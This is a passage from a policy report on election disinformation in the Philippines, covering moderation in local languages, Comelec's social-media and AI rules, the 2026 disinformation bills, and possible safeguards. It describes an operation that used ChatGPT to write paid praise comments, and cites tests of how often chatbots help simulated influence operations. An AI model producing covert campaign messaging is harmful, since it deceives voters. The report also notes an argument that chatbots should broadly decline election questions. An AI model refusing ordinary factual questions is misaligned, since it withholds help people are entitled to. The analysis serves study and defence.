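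Meta doesn't appear to have published the number of reviewers who work in Filipino. When the Philippine government pressed the company about misinformation, it replied that it had 40,000 people working on the problem worldwide and had spent $30 billion on it, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation*. Neither figure shows how many reviewers can read a comment in Cebuano. Meta also said that more government agencies have direct access to its reporting channel in the Philippines than in any other country. The president's communications office is among the agencies with a special channel for urgent cases. Such access may speed up the removal of a false polling date, but the president's staff have little reason to report fake accounts that praise the president.

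The best research on moderation outside English is *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), an 18-month study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation. It compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It found that companies combine manual and automated enforcement, and that users find the results inconsistent. Some users find ways to resist decisions they consider unfair.

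The training data for moderation systems in North Africa doesn't capture the variety of Maghrebi Arabic dialects, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) report on Kiswahili. The Philippines has a similar problem on a larger scale, since its regional languages differ more than dialects do and people mix them with English. Software trained only on formal Tagalog may miss an insult in Taglish or mistake a joke for a threat. Iyer (2025) notes in *Lost in Translation* that inaccurate moderation of Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili eroded trust in platforms and suppressed free speech. Platforms therefore do harm by removing legitimate posts as well as by missing bad ones.

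More data would help but might not be enough. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. They argue that the way companies build automated moderation adds to the disadvantage these languages face from a shortage of text. Tamil has more than 80 million speakers, so its moderation problems are hard to blame on a lack of people who write it. Filipino has about as many, counting second-language speakers.

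None of these studies measured error rates in Filipino. The interviews show which parts of the process are likely to break down, but they can't show how often a system fails.

### Automation and fact-checking in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would cut back on outside moderation contractors and rely more on AI (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests. By the end of 2026 they are due to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content.

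Meta's move to AI moderation could help Filipino users. A language model can read a Cebuano post at any hour without waiting for a Cebuano-speaking reviewer, of whom there may be very few. Meta expects the new systems to cover many more languages and raise fewer false alarms. mashdigi's *Meta announces it will fully transition its content moderation to AI* puts the coverage at "98% of languages", which can't be true of the world's several thousand languages and may be a misreported claim about speakers. Coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since OpenAI's filter accepts Tagalog text but caught only 22% of the harmful prompts. To show that automation has improved moderation in the Philippines, Meta would have to publish error rates for Filipino and Cebuano from before and after the change.

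It is also unclear whether Meta will keep working with fact-checkers outside the United States. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and use Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. In a report on its work in Europe in the second half of 2025, updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) stated that it was still evaluating whether to apply those changes. It seems to have made no similar public statement about the Philippines. Community Notes might work badly for a local rumour, because enough people have to notice the post, know the facts and rate the note before polls close.

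### Fake accounts in the 2025 midterms

Before the May 2025 midterms, the most widely reported figures on fake accounts came from Cyabra, an Israeli company that uses AI to identify them. Cyabra examined discussion on X of former president Rodrigo Duterte's arrest on an International Criminal Court warrant. About a third of the accounts were fake, and most of these praised Duterte or attacked the court, according to *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippines election* (2025), a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. In a second study, Cyabra attributed up to 45% of discussion about the election to fake accounts.

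These shares are much higher than Meta's estimate that fake accounts made up 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in late 2025. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Cyabra looked at one heated subject on a different platform, and an organised campaign would concentrate its accounts there. "Up to 45%" is also a maximum, and a few busy accounts can produce a large share of a discussion.

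A bigger doubt is how often Cyabra's software mistakes a real person for a fake. Reuters reported that the accounts were hard to distinguish from real people, which makes errors more likely in both directions. If the software flags 33% of accounts, the true share of fakes is:

true share = (33% − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the detection method catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. The true share of fake accounts would be about 29%, close to the headline figure. If it wrongly flagged 25% of real accounts, the true share would be 12%. That higher error rate is plausible because a passionate Duterte supporter with no profile photo who posts slogans all day can look a lot like a paid operator. To check the figure, independent researchers would need the list of accounts and a sample whose owners they could identify.

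Nine days after the Reuters report, two leaders of the House of Representatives used the numbers to call fake pro-Duterte accounts a serious threat to democracy, according to Cervantes (2025), in *Fake social media accounts threaten PH democracy, lawmakers warn*. The House had impeached Vice President Sara Duterte that February, so its leaders had a political interest in the finding, though they may still have been right about the accounts.

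Philippine journalists found fake accounts by other methods. From late 2024 to mid-2025, the news site PressOne.PH tracked more than 200 accounts, many with Chinese names, that smeared President Marcos and supported Sara Duterte, according to PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025). CSIS's *Midterm Outlooks* mentions a February 2025 report of similar accounts that attacked the government's position on the South China Sea. A Chinese name is weak evidence of who controls an account, since anyone can choose one and an operator hiding a link to China would presumably avoid one.

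Rappler had much stronger evidence for a different network because it obtained internal documents. The network's fake accounts posed as teachers, government employees and construction workers, spread pro-Beijing messages and tried to drown out criticism of China. According to PCIJ, the operation cost 3.7 million pesos, or about €65,000 at the exchange rate used earlier. Journalists used the documents to connect the accounts to the people who managed them, a link they could hardly have made with text analysis alone.

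The Sigla Research Center, a Philippine research group, studied disinformation messages and the people behind them rather than counting accounts. From their fieldwork for the centre, Lanuza and colleagues distinguish disinformation that makes sense only in one locality from stories that spread easily between local and national politics. Stories that spread this way are more likely to reach fact-checkers and to appear in a language that moderation software handles fairly well. A local story may circulate entirely in Ilocano and depend on a family feud that no outsider would recognise.

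PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drives 2025 midterm election narratives* reports that Sigla also found a revival of what it calls "false victimhood", in which politicians present themselves as persecuted underdogs to deflect criticism. The centre links this tactic to both the Marcos and Duterte families. This kind of research explains why a message appeals to people, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the accounts behind it are fake. Calling someone's victimhood false can also be a political judgement, since a politician may be guilty of something and still be treated unfairly.

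### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if paid comments are rare. Suppose Filipinos post a million comments about an election and 1,000 of them are paid. A detector that catches 90% of the paid comments and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones will flag 900 paid comments and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 11 out of 12 alarms will be false.

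The table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of paid comments.

| Paid comments per million | Paid comments flagged | Genuine comments flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

At 30 seconds per comment, a reviewer would need more than 11 eight-hour days to check the 10,890 alarms in the first row. If the platform deleted all the flagged comments without review, it would remove 11 genuine comments for every paid one. Many of the genuine comments would come from people with strong political opinions, who would have good reason to complain of censorship.

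A detector that works less well in Filipino would make this worse, and false alarms matter more than misses. If it caught only 60% of the paid comments in the first row, the share of correct alarms would fall from 8% to 6%. If it caught 90% but wrongly flagged 3% of genuine comments, reviewers would face nearly 31,000 alarms, and only 3% of them would be correct. Most of the filters in the Tagalog test had false alarm rates far above 3% on the general prompts, though they did much better on the everyday Philippine ones. LlamaGuard-3, for example, wrongly flagged 15% of the safe general prompts but less than 1% of the safe Philippine ones. A platform would therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on real Filipino comments before it could predict reviewers' workload.

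A larger share of alarms would be correct when an operation concentrates on a few targets. Operation High Five left several hundred of the 23,000 comments under one ABS-CBN post, or between 1% and 2%. At that rate, roughly half to two-thirds of the alarms would be correct, assuming the detector can recognise a paid comment at all.

### Comments that break no rule

A comment under a news story might read "Ang sipag ni Mayor, salamat po!" ("The mayor works so hard, thank you!"). It contains no threat, slur or false claim about voting, and it even includes *po*, a marker of politeness. It is ordinary political speech if a grateful resident posts it, but part of a covert campaign if a worker posts it from one of forty fake accounts. A system that examines only the words can't distinguish the two cases, even with a perfect English translation.

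The 90% detection rate in the example is therefore too high for comments like this one. A human reviewer fluent in Tagalog would have the same problem, because the review queue shows one friendly sentence and nothing that makes it suspicious. "False victimhood" is also hard to moderate by content. A post that calls a politician the victim of a plot usually expresses an opinion, and platforms that removed such posts would silence many sincere supporters.

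Chatbot filters face this difficulty before any comments are posted. A campaign volunteer and a troll manager could both ask for 50 short comments praising the mayor, and the volunteer's request would be harmless. High Five's user asked for such comments in both English and Taglish, so poor language coverage can't be the main reason ChatGPT wrote them.

Better moderation in Philippine languages would still help with content that breaks rules, such as threats against a candidate or a false polling date in Waray. For friendly comments, the useful evidence is how the accounts behave, such as whether they all appear in the same week, follow nobody and reply to the same news reports. Platforms can observe this in any language. But some paid supporters post under their own names to followers who know them, as vloggers did in Laoag in 2025. Their accounts are real, their praise may be sincere, and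 they hide only the payment.

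## What have election authorities and lawmakers done?

Since 2019 the Philippine election commission, Comelec, has required candidates to register their campaign accounts, and for the 2025 midterms it also told them to label AI-generated material. These rules apply mainly to candidates, so they don't cover many of the people paid to post for them. The House of Representatives has since approved criminal penalties for false information. Press freedom groups fear that the state would use the penalties against critics, and some of the politicians in charge may be clients of disinformation firms.

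### Tracking campaign costs in 2019

Comelec, the Philippine election commission, enforces an election code that dates from 1985, and the 2016 campaign showed that it could trace little of a campaign's online activity. Duterte's social media chief said he had built a network of up to 500 volunteers with 10 million pesos, according to Rappler (2019). Duterte's expense report gave no separate figure for social media and combined internet advertising with newspapers, radio and television in one entry of 343.69 million pesos.

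For the 2019 midterms, Comelec issued its first social media rules, Resolution 10488. Candidates and parties had to register their official pages, and every campaign item had to show who had paid for it. Influencers had to report paid work for candidates, and internet companies had to report who bought political advertisements. Comelec wanted to monitor spending, not content. It also planned to count the cost of troll farms towards candidates' spending limits, according to GMA News Online's *Comelec to include social media activities in campaign spending limit guidelines*. Its spokesman, who had ten people to do the monitoring, admitted that this would be the hardest cost to track.

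In principle, a candidate who failed to register their social media accounts risked one to six years in prison, the loss of the vote and a ban from public office. Santos (2019) reported that only 1,473 of 43,554 candidates had registered by early April 2019. Some of the rest presumably had no accounts, but full enforcement could have meant tens of thousands of prosecutions. The election lawyer Emil Marañon doubted that any penalty applied, because Congress had passed the Fair Elections Act before social media existed.

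Only 16 of the 62 Senate candidates declared any social media costs in their spending reports, and Facebook was the only internet company to file the required report, according to PCIJ's *Have candidates been transparent about their campaign spending on social media?* Former Comelec commissioner Luie Guia thought it "almost impossible" for Comelec to discover undeclared payments to influencers by itself. The spending limits, unchanged since 1991, also give candidates a reason to hide costs. Several candidates told EU observers in 2025 that the limits prevented them from reporting truthfully.

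Comelec tightened its advertising rules for the 2022 election by allowing only registered pages to run campaign advertisements. This made little difference to the disinformation industry, which rarely uses official pages.

### AI labels and fake accounts in Resolution 11064

Comelec began regulating campaign content as well as cost with its *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), better known as Resolution 11064. Candidates and parties had until 13 December 2024 to register their accounts, websites, podcasts and blogs. They also had to file a notarised promise not to use them for disinformation or accept foreign funding for their online campaigns.

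Candidates who used AI in campaign material had to add a notice explaining how AI had altered it and confirming that everyone depicted had consented. On a poster, the notice had to be at least as large as the biggest lettering. In a video, it had to appear in writing and in speech at the beginning and end. The resolution sets no format for plain text, so it is unclear how a candidate should label a post that a chatbot wrote.

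The resolution also bans the use of methods such as bots, fake accounts, deepfakes and coordinated inauthentic behaviour to spread disinformation or misinformation. A Comelec task force could collect evidence, order suspects to explain themselves, file complaints and ask platforms to remove posts.

For penalties, Comelec relied on section 261(z)(11) of the 1985 code. That section punishes anyone who spreads false reports about matters such as a postponed election or a relocated polling place in order to disrupt the vote or confuse voters. The invented page that moved polling day to Tuesday would be a clear case. But Comelec applied the section to false claims for or against a candidate, which its wording doesn't obviously cover. Comelec also defined misinformation as false information spread with or without intent to mislead, while the code requires that the person meant to disrupt the vote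 or confuse voters.

The first version of the resolution required people to register any account they ran mainly to promote or attack a candidate. The rule was apparently meant to regulate paid influencers, according to a comment in *Comelec may repeal rule on socmed accounts registration*, but it also covered unpaid supporters. Antonio Tinio, the president of a teachers' group, met Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, in November 2024 and said that Garcia conceded it was an overreach. Comelec then dropped the requirement for private individuals, citing their freedom of expression. The change was reasonable, but it also exempted paid influencers.

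The table applies the amended resolution to five cases. The answers are readings of its text, not rulings.

| Case | Does the amended resolution apply? |
|---|---|
| A candidate posts an AI-generated video without a notice | Yes |
| Forty fake accounts spread a false polling date | Yes, and so does the 1985 code |
| Forty fake accounts praise a mayor without making a false claim | Probably not, unless Comelec treats the fake identities as false information |
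| An influencer praises a candidate and hides the payment | Not if the praise is truthful, though the candidate should declare the cost |
| A chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date | No, because the resolution covers only campaigning |

The third case closely resembles Operation High Five. Platforms define coordinated inauthentic behaviour by how accounts behave, but Comelec's definition also requires the accounts to spread false, misleading or manipulated information. The resolution is also about campaigning for or against candidates, and High Five's comments praised a president who was not on the ballot. The best-documented Philippine case of a firm using a language model for political deception may therefore have broken none of these rules.

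### Enforcement in the 2025 midterms

More candidates registered social media accounts for the 2025 elections than in 2019, when Santos counted about one in 30. The table combines Santos's figures with two reports on 2025, *Only 31% of bets in 2025 polls register social media accounts* (Cabalza, 2024) and *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners* (Aning, 2025).

| Registered accounts | 2019 midterms | 2025 midterms |
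|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 3% of 43,554 | 31% of 43,033 |
| Senate candidates | 29 of 62 | 29 of 66 |
| Party lists | 69 of 134 | 85 of 155 |

The lower two rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 figures include only candidates and parties with complete paperwork. Four more Senate candidates and 12 party lists had filed papers that were late, inconsistent or not notarised. Comelec threatened to have accounts taken down if their owners had not complied, but at least three Senate candidates with registration problems said nobody had officially told them.

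During the campaign, Comelec sent Meta 1,326 requests to remove individual posts, and Meta granted 94% of them within 24 hours, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025). That is fast enough to limit the damage from many posts giving false polling dates. But the approval rate doesn't show how many of the posts were false, and Comelec doesn't seem to have published a list that outsiders could check.

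The EU observers concluded that disinformation had a limited impact on the campaign and partly credited Comelec. One of their reasons was that VERA Files and Rappler had reviewed only 57 election-related posts. But that count depends on how many posts fact-checkers have time to review, and it leaves out paid praise that makes no factual claim. The observers also heard that troll farms had become harder to detect because they no longer relied on identical messages. Artificially inflating follower counts is legal, and some candidates did it, in some cases by more than a million.

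Even visible breaches of campaign rules could go unpunished. Campaigning is banned in the last two days before the vote, but the observers found 54 political advertisements, worth about 9 million pesos, still running on Facebook.

Comelec's most prominent case was against a critic of its vote-counting machines. In January 2025 Jeryll Respicio, a lawyer running for vice mayor of the town of Reina Mercedes in the northern province of Isabela, posted videos claiming that the machines could be manipulated if they went online before printing the results. Facebook removed the videos on 10 February at the task force's request. Comelec then filed a criminal complaint and said it would also seek to disqualify him, disbar him and revoke his accountant's licence, according to *Comelec sues local bet who claimed ACMs hackable* (Aning, 2025).

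Respicio's evidence was weak, since he admitted he had not had access to a machine or its source code. Garcia replied that the machines print the results before they connect to the internet. That explanation was a good answer to the videos and did not require prosecuting Respicio. The EU observers cited the case as an example of Comelec responding punitively to concerns about the election.

Respicio won by 6,042 votes to 5,456. Comelec suspended his proclamation as winner because of the disqualification case it had brought itself. In early June, three of its commissioners lifted the suspension and ordered local officials to proclaim him, as *Comelec lifts suspension, orders proclamation of winning Isabela vice mayor* reports.

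### Who should make the rules?

The EU observers also questioned whether Comelec had the authority to make some of these rules. Congress had not changed the election statutes since 2022, so Comelec introduced major changes by resolution, including rules on digital campaigning and AI. Most of the people the observers consulted welcomed the changes. But the observers found that some resolutions had "effectively created new rules", and that this arguably amounted to "de facto law-making". Anyone Comelec punishes under such a rule could ask the Supreme Court to strike it down.

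Garcia, who signed Resolution 11064 as Comelec's chairman in 2024, had raised the same problem in 2019 as a private election lawyer. He asked whether Comelec was "legislating" when it should only be executive, and he expected the question to reach the Supreme Court.

Election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh nonetheless turned to the resolution as a "Philippine model" when they wrote their own rules on AI in campaigns, according to a country profile from Arizona State University.

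### The disinformation bills of 2026

A statute would settle the question of Comelec's authority, and the Congress elected in 2025 has several proposals before it. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) describes a package of bills that would let authorities order the removal of disinformation and fine or imprison publishers, platforms or individuals who refuse. Some of the bills would protect legitimate journalism, but others would treat being a journalist as an aggravating circumstance that triggers the maximum penalty, so a reporter could receive a longer sentence than a paid troll for the same false story.

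In June 2026 the House passed a bill against troll farms, bot networks, fake-account groups and foreign-backed influence operations. It also covers AI-generated or manipulated images, video and audio that people release without disclosure in order to mislead, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). By that description, it would not require labels on text such as High Five's comments. CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, as making it a crime to deliberately create and spread false information deemed to cause public harm.

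These descriptions emphasise different things. Officials can identify fake accounts by their conduct alone, but to punish false information, an official or a court has to decide what is true and what counts as public harm.

Supporters of the bill can point to the scale of organised manipulation. In 2025, House leaders used Cyabra's estimates to argue that fake pro-Duterte accounts threatened democracy. In August 2026, House majority leader Sandro Marcos, the president's eldest son, asked Congress to prioritise a bill against disinformation as long as it was "balanced", according to *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026).

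Journalists and researchers objected that the bill would let the state decide what is false. Press freedom advocates told Chua that vague definitions and broad removal powers could expand state control over speech. The National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, which defends civil liberties, made a similar argument in September. Other media advocates want Congress to start with general rules for responsible AI use, on matters such as transparency and privacy. Those rules would not require the government to judge what is true, but they also would not apply to a troll farm whose staff write posts without AI.

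The bill was still only a proposal in September 2026, and there seems to be no report since then that it has become law.

The government has also acted without a new law. In March 2026 the Presidential Communications Office launched "Oplan Kontra Fake News" (roughly, "Operation Against Fake News") with major news organisations. The campaign could be useful if it spreads Comelec's corrections quickly. But the office is badly placed to judge claims about the president or his rivals, because it also promotes the president and controls policy and senior appointments at the state media. The EU observers found that both state broadcasters they monitored were visibly critical of the Dutertes during the 2025 campaign.

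### Chatbot rules in Brazil and Sri Lanka

The Philippine rules and bills mainly cover people who publish content. Rules in Brazil and Sri Lanka also cover the answers chatbots give to voters.

In Brazil the rules come from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and decides disputes about them. In 2024 the court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated campaign material. Ekō's audit found chatbots recommending candidates before the October 2026 election. These recommendations broke electoral law, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*. The OECD marks that summary as AI-generated, and it doesn't cite the provision involved, so it is weak evidence of exactly what the law forbids.

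A ban on recommendations is fairly easy to test, because an auditor can read an answer and see whether it tells the voter whom to choose. A company can also comply by instructing its chatbot to decline such requests. But the ban doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving the wrong polling date.

Sri Lanka's Election Commission addressed false answers directly in its media guidelines of March 2025, telling "administrators of the internet" to ensure that AI programs do not spread false news or distorted information about parties, candidates or elections. The term is vague and could mean the company that trained a model, the search engine that displays its answers or the telecoms firm that carries them. No company can guarantee compliance, since all current chatbots make some mistakes. If every company is in breach, the authorities can choose which ones to pursue.

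A month later, Democracy Reporting International tested four chatbots and found that all of them gave false or misleading answers. It urged the companies either to comply fully with the guidelines or to send voters to official sources, and it asked the commission to work with the companies on monitoring. Google's Gemini had refused questions about Germany's election earlier in 2025, but it answered every question about Sri Lanka's, some wrongly. The researchers took this as a sign that companies fix problems in one place at a time instead of applying the same safeguards everywhere.

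Neither country seems to have penalized a chatbot company as a result. In both cases, a private group found the problem by asking questions that election officials could have asked.

### Politicians as clients and regulators

Philippine politicians would have to support any law against disinformation, and they are the industry's main customers. Ong and Cabañes found teams working for clients in every camp, often from inside a politician's own office. Members of political dynasties held four out of five seats in the outgoing Congress in 2025, according to a civil society count that the EU observers cite. Belonging to a political family doesn't show that someone has hired trolls, and there is no public evidence that the House bill's supporters did. But a legislator who had hired them would have good reason to want a law that spared them.

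A law against false information could favour incumbents even if officials applied it honestly. Suppose a mayor pays for forty accounts that praise his hard work, while his rival pays for forty that falsely accuse him of theft. Both have deceived voters about who is speaking, but only the rival's accounts have made a false claim. The mayor can campaign on praise because he has a record to exaggerate, while a challenger usually has to attack the incumbent. Officials who wanted to abuse the law could also treat a true accusation as false because no court had confirmed it.

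Such abuse has some precedent. The broadcaster ABS-CBN, which had criticized Duterte, lost its franchise in 2020, a decision many people considered politically motivated. The EU Election Observation Mission also reports that prosecutors have used libel and sedition laws to silence critics.

The usual reply is that a court or an independent commission should hold the power. The constitution makes Comelec independent, although the president appoints its members with the consent of a commission of legislators. Comelec's record gives this reply some support. It withdrew the registration rule for private individuals within two months of issuing it, and its own commissioners allowed Respicio to take office.

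The same case exposes a conflict of interest that has little to do with politicians' influence. Resolution 11064 forbids disinformation against Comelec itself, so Comelec can be the alleged victim, the investigator and the complainant, and then decide whether the accused may take office. Even a commission with no interest in protecting the president has an interest in protecting its own reputation. Comelec also used its wide discretion in 2024 to reject 118 of 184 applications to run for the Senate in the midterms. The EU observers thought its criteria were too subjective.

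Disputes over congressional results go to tribunals, each with three Supreme Court justices and six legislators, rather than to ordinary courts. The Supreme Court protected political speech in 2024 when it ruled that linking candidates or voters to insurgents without clear evidence violates their rights, according to the observers. But it has no deadline for deciding disputes over election results, and some can remain pending for years.

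A judge who takes two weeks to rule can't stop a false polling date posted on the Saturday before a Monday vote. Comelec's 24-hour arrangement with Meta is far more useful for such posts, and anyone can check the true date. Respicio's videos, by contrast, had been online for more than two weeks when Facebook removed them, and the election was still three months away, so a judge had time to hear both sides first.

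## Which safeguards and monitoring suit these elections?

The safeguards against paid disinformation that best suit Philippine elections examine accounts and payments rather than words, because they don't need software that reads Taglish or Waray well. The most promising step against chatbot errors is to keep an official election record current in several languages and to test chatbots' answers before each vote. The main difficulty is political, since measures that reach the people who pay for disinformation mostly depend on politicians, some of whom are the industry's clients.

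### Four tests for any measure

A measure can work well in an American election and badly in a Philippine one. Four questions help to predict this:

- Language: does it work even if the people or software involved read the local language poorly?
- Capture: could a politician who buys disinformation block the measure or turn it against rivals?
- Payers: does it reach strategists and clients, or only low-paid operators?
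- Cost: can a Philippine newsroom, university or election office afford it?

The table gives a rough judgement on seven measures.

| Measure | Language | Capture | Payers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting accounts by behaviour | Mostly works in any language | Difficult, since platforms decide | Rarely reaches them | Platforms pay |
| Bans and reports by AI companies | Works where the model reads the language | Difficult, since the companies are foreign | Sometimes names the firm | Free to local bodies |
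| Safeguard models for local languages | Tagalog but not Cebuano | Possible through the training labels | Doesn't reach them | Cheap to run, costly to train |
| Disclosure of campaign spending | Needs no reading of posts | Easy, since politicians write the rules | Reaches them directly | Needs auditors |
| Advertising and PR codes | Need no reading of posts | Easy, since the industry polices itself | Reach strategists but not clients | Cheap |
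| Fact-checking coalitions | Need native speakers | Difficult with many members | Don't reach them | Moderate, often with outside money |
| Researchers' access to platform data | Helps in any language | Depends on who approves applicants | Gives clues but rarely proof | Affordable once a company grants it |

### Removing accounts

Platforms can remove a network without judging what it posts, as Facebook did with Twinmark in 2019. High Five's empty accounts would have looked suspicious even to a moderator who couldn't read Taglish.

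Understanding the language still matters when someone appeals a removal. Forty relatives of a mayor who all share his posts within an hour can look like forty fake accounts, and a reviewer may have to read their messages to see that they know one another. Removal also does little harm to the client, because new accounts are cheap and the strategist keeps the contract.

Politicians have little control over what a platform's software finds, but they can choose which rivals to report. Ong and Cabañes want platforms to let outsiders audit their decisions on bans. An auditor could then count how many of the removed networks had supported each political camp and check who had reported them.

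AI companies have a different kind of evidence, such as High Five's pitches to clients. OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whoever asks for it, so the company doesn't have to work out whether a request for 50 comments praising a mayoral candidate comes from a volunteer or a troll manager. The rule might not cover praise for President Marcos, who wasn't a candidate in 2025, but OpenAI also bans deception about the origin of AI-generated content.

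Tests suggest that a persistent operator would still get some help. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes simulated conversations that imitate the step-by-step tactics of influence operations. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one inappropriate response would be 46% for Opus (1 − 0.94¹⁰) and 65% for Sonnet. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic may notice the account before the tenth. But the company doesn't say whether any of the conversations were in Filipino, and an operator who gives up on Claude can switch to an open model.

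Stricter AI rules would also leave a lot of deception untouched. Just before the May 2025 vote, VERA Files' *PHL Vote 2025* reported that simple manipulations still outnumbered AI fakes among the items fact-checkers flagged. When AI companies ban users, they could help more by giving Philippine journalists and researchers the account names and web addresses they find. Sharing these only with the government would be risky, because someone in the government might be paying for the disinformation.

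Safeguard models for local languages are affordable but less useful here. Tasawong and colleagues plan to release SEA-Guard openly in versions with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At two bytes per parameter, they need roughly 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory, so a university could run one on a single good graphics card. A newsroom that built its own voter chatbot could use SEA-Guard to catch threats and abuse in Tagalog, but it wouldn't stop polite paid praise. Whoever labels the training data also decides what counts as harmful, so a government office that paid for a Cebuano version could ask for criticism of the president to be labeled harmful.

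### Following the money

Disclosure of campaign spending is the most direct way to reach the people who pay for disinformation, but in practice Comelec mostly has only candidates' own accounts of their spending. A stronger rule would require the candidate, the PR firm and the influencers each to file a report, so that Comelec could compare them. If a candidate for mayor declared no social media costs while a Manila agency reported 600,000 pesos from his brother for "community management", an auditor could spot the mismatch without reading any posts.

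Campaign spending forms should name the services that campaigns tend to leave out. Ong and Cabañes found that politicians rarely declare what they pay search specialists, and they could also leave out payments to firms that try to influence chatbot answers. The Philippine Congress would also have to raise the spending limits from 1991, because campaigns that reported honestly would often be admitting that they had exceeded them.

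Comparing invoices won't expose salaried political staff who run fake accounts, or two parties who agree to hide a payment. Insiders have supplied much of the best evidence in such cases, including the documents behind Rappler's report on the pro-Beijing network. Legally protecting junior workers who hand over documents might therefore achieve more than adding another reporting form.

Comelec might investigate only the president's opponents. It could reduce this risk by choosing which candidates to audit by public lottery. A lottery would also let it estimate how common undeclared payments are, an estimate nobody has now. If it audited 200 of the roughly 43,000 candidates and found undeclared payments in 60 cases, it could estimate that audits would find such payments for about 30% of all candidates, give or take six percentage points. But 200 audits would be a lot of work for an office that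 assigned ten people to social media monitoring in 2019.

Ong and Cabañes also recommend self-regulation by advertising and PR professionals and by influencers. The industry already has an Ad Standards Council, which reviews advertisements, but in 2018 its rules covered neither influencers hired for public relations nor political consulting. A useful code would require agencies to disclose their political clients to their corporate clients. Unlike freelance operators who use false names, strategists who also work for household brands have a reputation to lose.

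Professional bodies can damage a firm. In 2017 the British PR trade association expelled Bell Pottinger over a racially divisive campaign in South Africa, and the firm collapsed about a week later. But Bell Pottinger was famous and the scandal was international. A small Manila agency could close and reopen under another name, and bans on political work at multinational agencies seem to have left that work to smaller ones. A professional code also doesn't bind a politician's chief of staff or a vlogger in Laoag.

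Ong and Cabañes also recommend better working conditions for young creative workers, to make them harder to recruit into disinformation work. This would be slow, and it would not deter people who take part out of loyalty or ambition.

### Fact-checkers and platform data

Tsek.ph, a joint project of universities, newsrooms and civil society groups, published fact-checks throughout the 2025 campaign. It has 34 participating institutions and initiatives, so one politician would have difficulty controlling it. Partnerships could still create pressure. An outlet that joins the government's Oplan Kontra Fake News may find it harder to convince Duterte supporters that its fact-checks are fair.

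Fact-checkers could save time by preparing for predictable rumours. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 election. Some received AI-written material refuting a type of election rumour in advance, such as claims about dead people on voter rolls, while others received material on an unrelated election topic. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims. The advance warning reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect remained when the researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again after the election.

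A plain article reduced belief about as well as a chatbot conversation, which is encouraging for groups with little money. Only about a tenth of participants received the article, so the study could have missed a small difference.

Rumours about postponed elections would be an obvious subject in the Philippines. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) rejects a claim by Vice President Sara Duterte's spokesperson that there might be no election in 2028. The claim was already circulating on Facebook in November 2026. Tsek.ph could publish a page in Filipino, Cebuano and Ilocano explaining who can legally postpone each kind of election. The page would have to avoid implying that all reports of postponement are false, because Congress did postpone the 2026 barangay election.

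Outsiders also need data to find networks that platforms miss. CrowdTangle, a Meta tool, let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram until Meta closed it in August 2024, nine months before the Philippine midterms. Researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but they have to work in a controlled environment, and commercial newsrooms generally don't qualify. These limits suit the Philippines poorly, because newsrooms there have done much of the work of exposing networks.

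Germany provides the best example of what access can achieve. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes a study of three state elections in 2024, in which the research group collected 598,717 chatbot responses. Microsoft also gave the group some Copilot usage data, which showed a few thousand queries probably related to the elections in the four days around each vote. Similar data for the Philippines would help to show how many voters ask chatbots about elections. However, AlgorithmWatch had little chance to ask for more data after seeing the first batch. EU law also gives researchers rights to platform data that seem to have no Philippine equivalent.

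Platforms should also keep records of the networks they remove, including when the accounts were created and what they posted. Otherwise, evidence that might identify the client who paid for a network disappears along with the accounts. An independent panel of universities would be a better judge of who may see the records than a government office, which might exclude its critics.

### Should chatbots decline election questions?

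Democracy Reporting International argues that, for questions about voting procedures, declining to answer "is often the safest option". Its earlier tests around European and German elections found outdated sources, wrong election dates and misleading information about registration. It therefore wants companies to train chatbots to decline questions about the electoral process and political matters and refer voters to the election authorities. Declining to answer prevents chatbots from giving the wrong polling date and costs local bodies nothing.

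Declining election questions reliably is hard because the software first has to recognise them. In the German study, Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about the election process but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates. Nobody seems to have measured how well such blocks work in Filipino or Cebuano.

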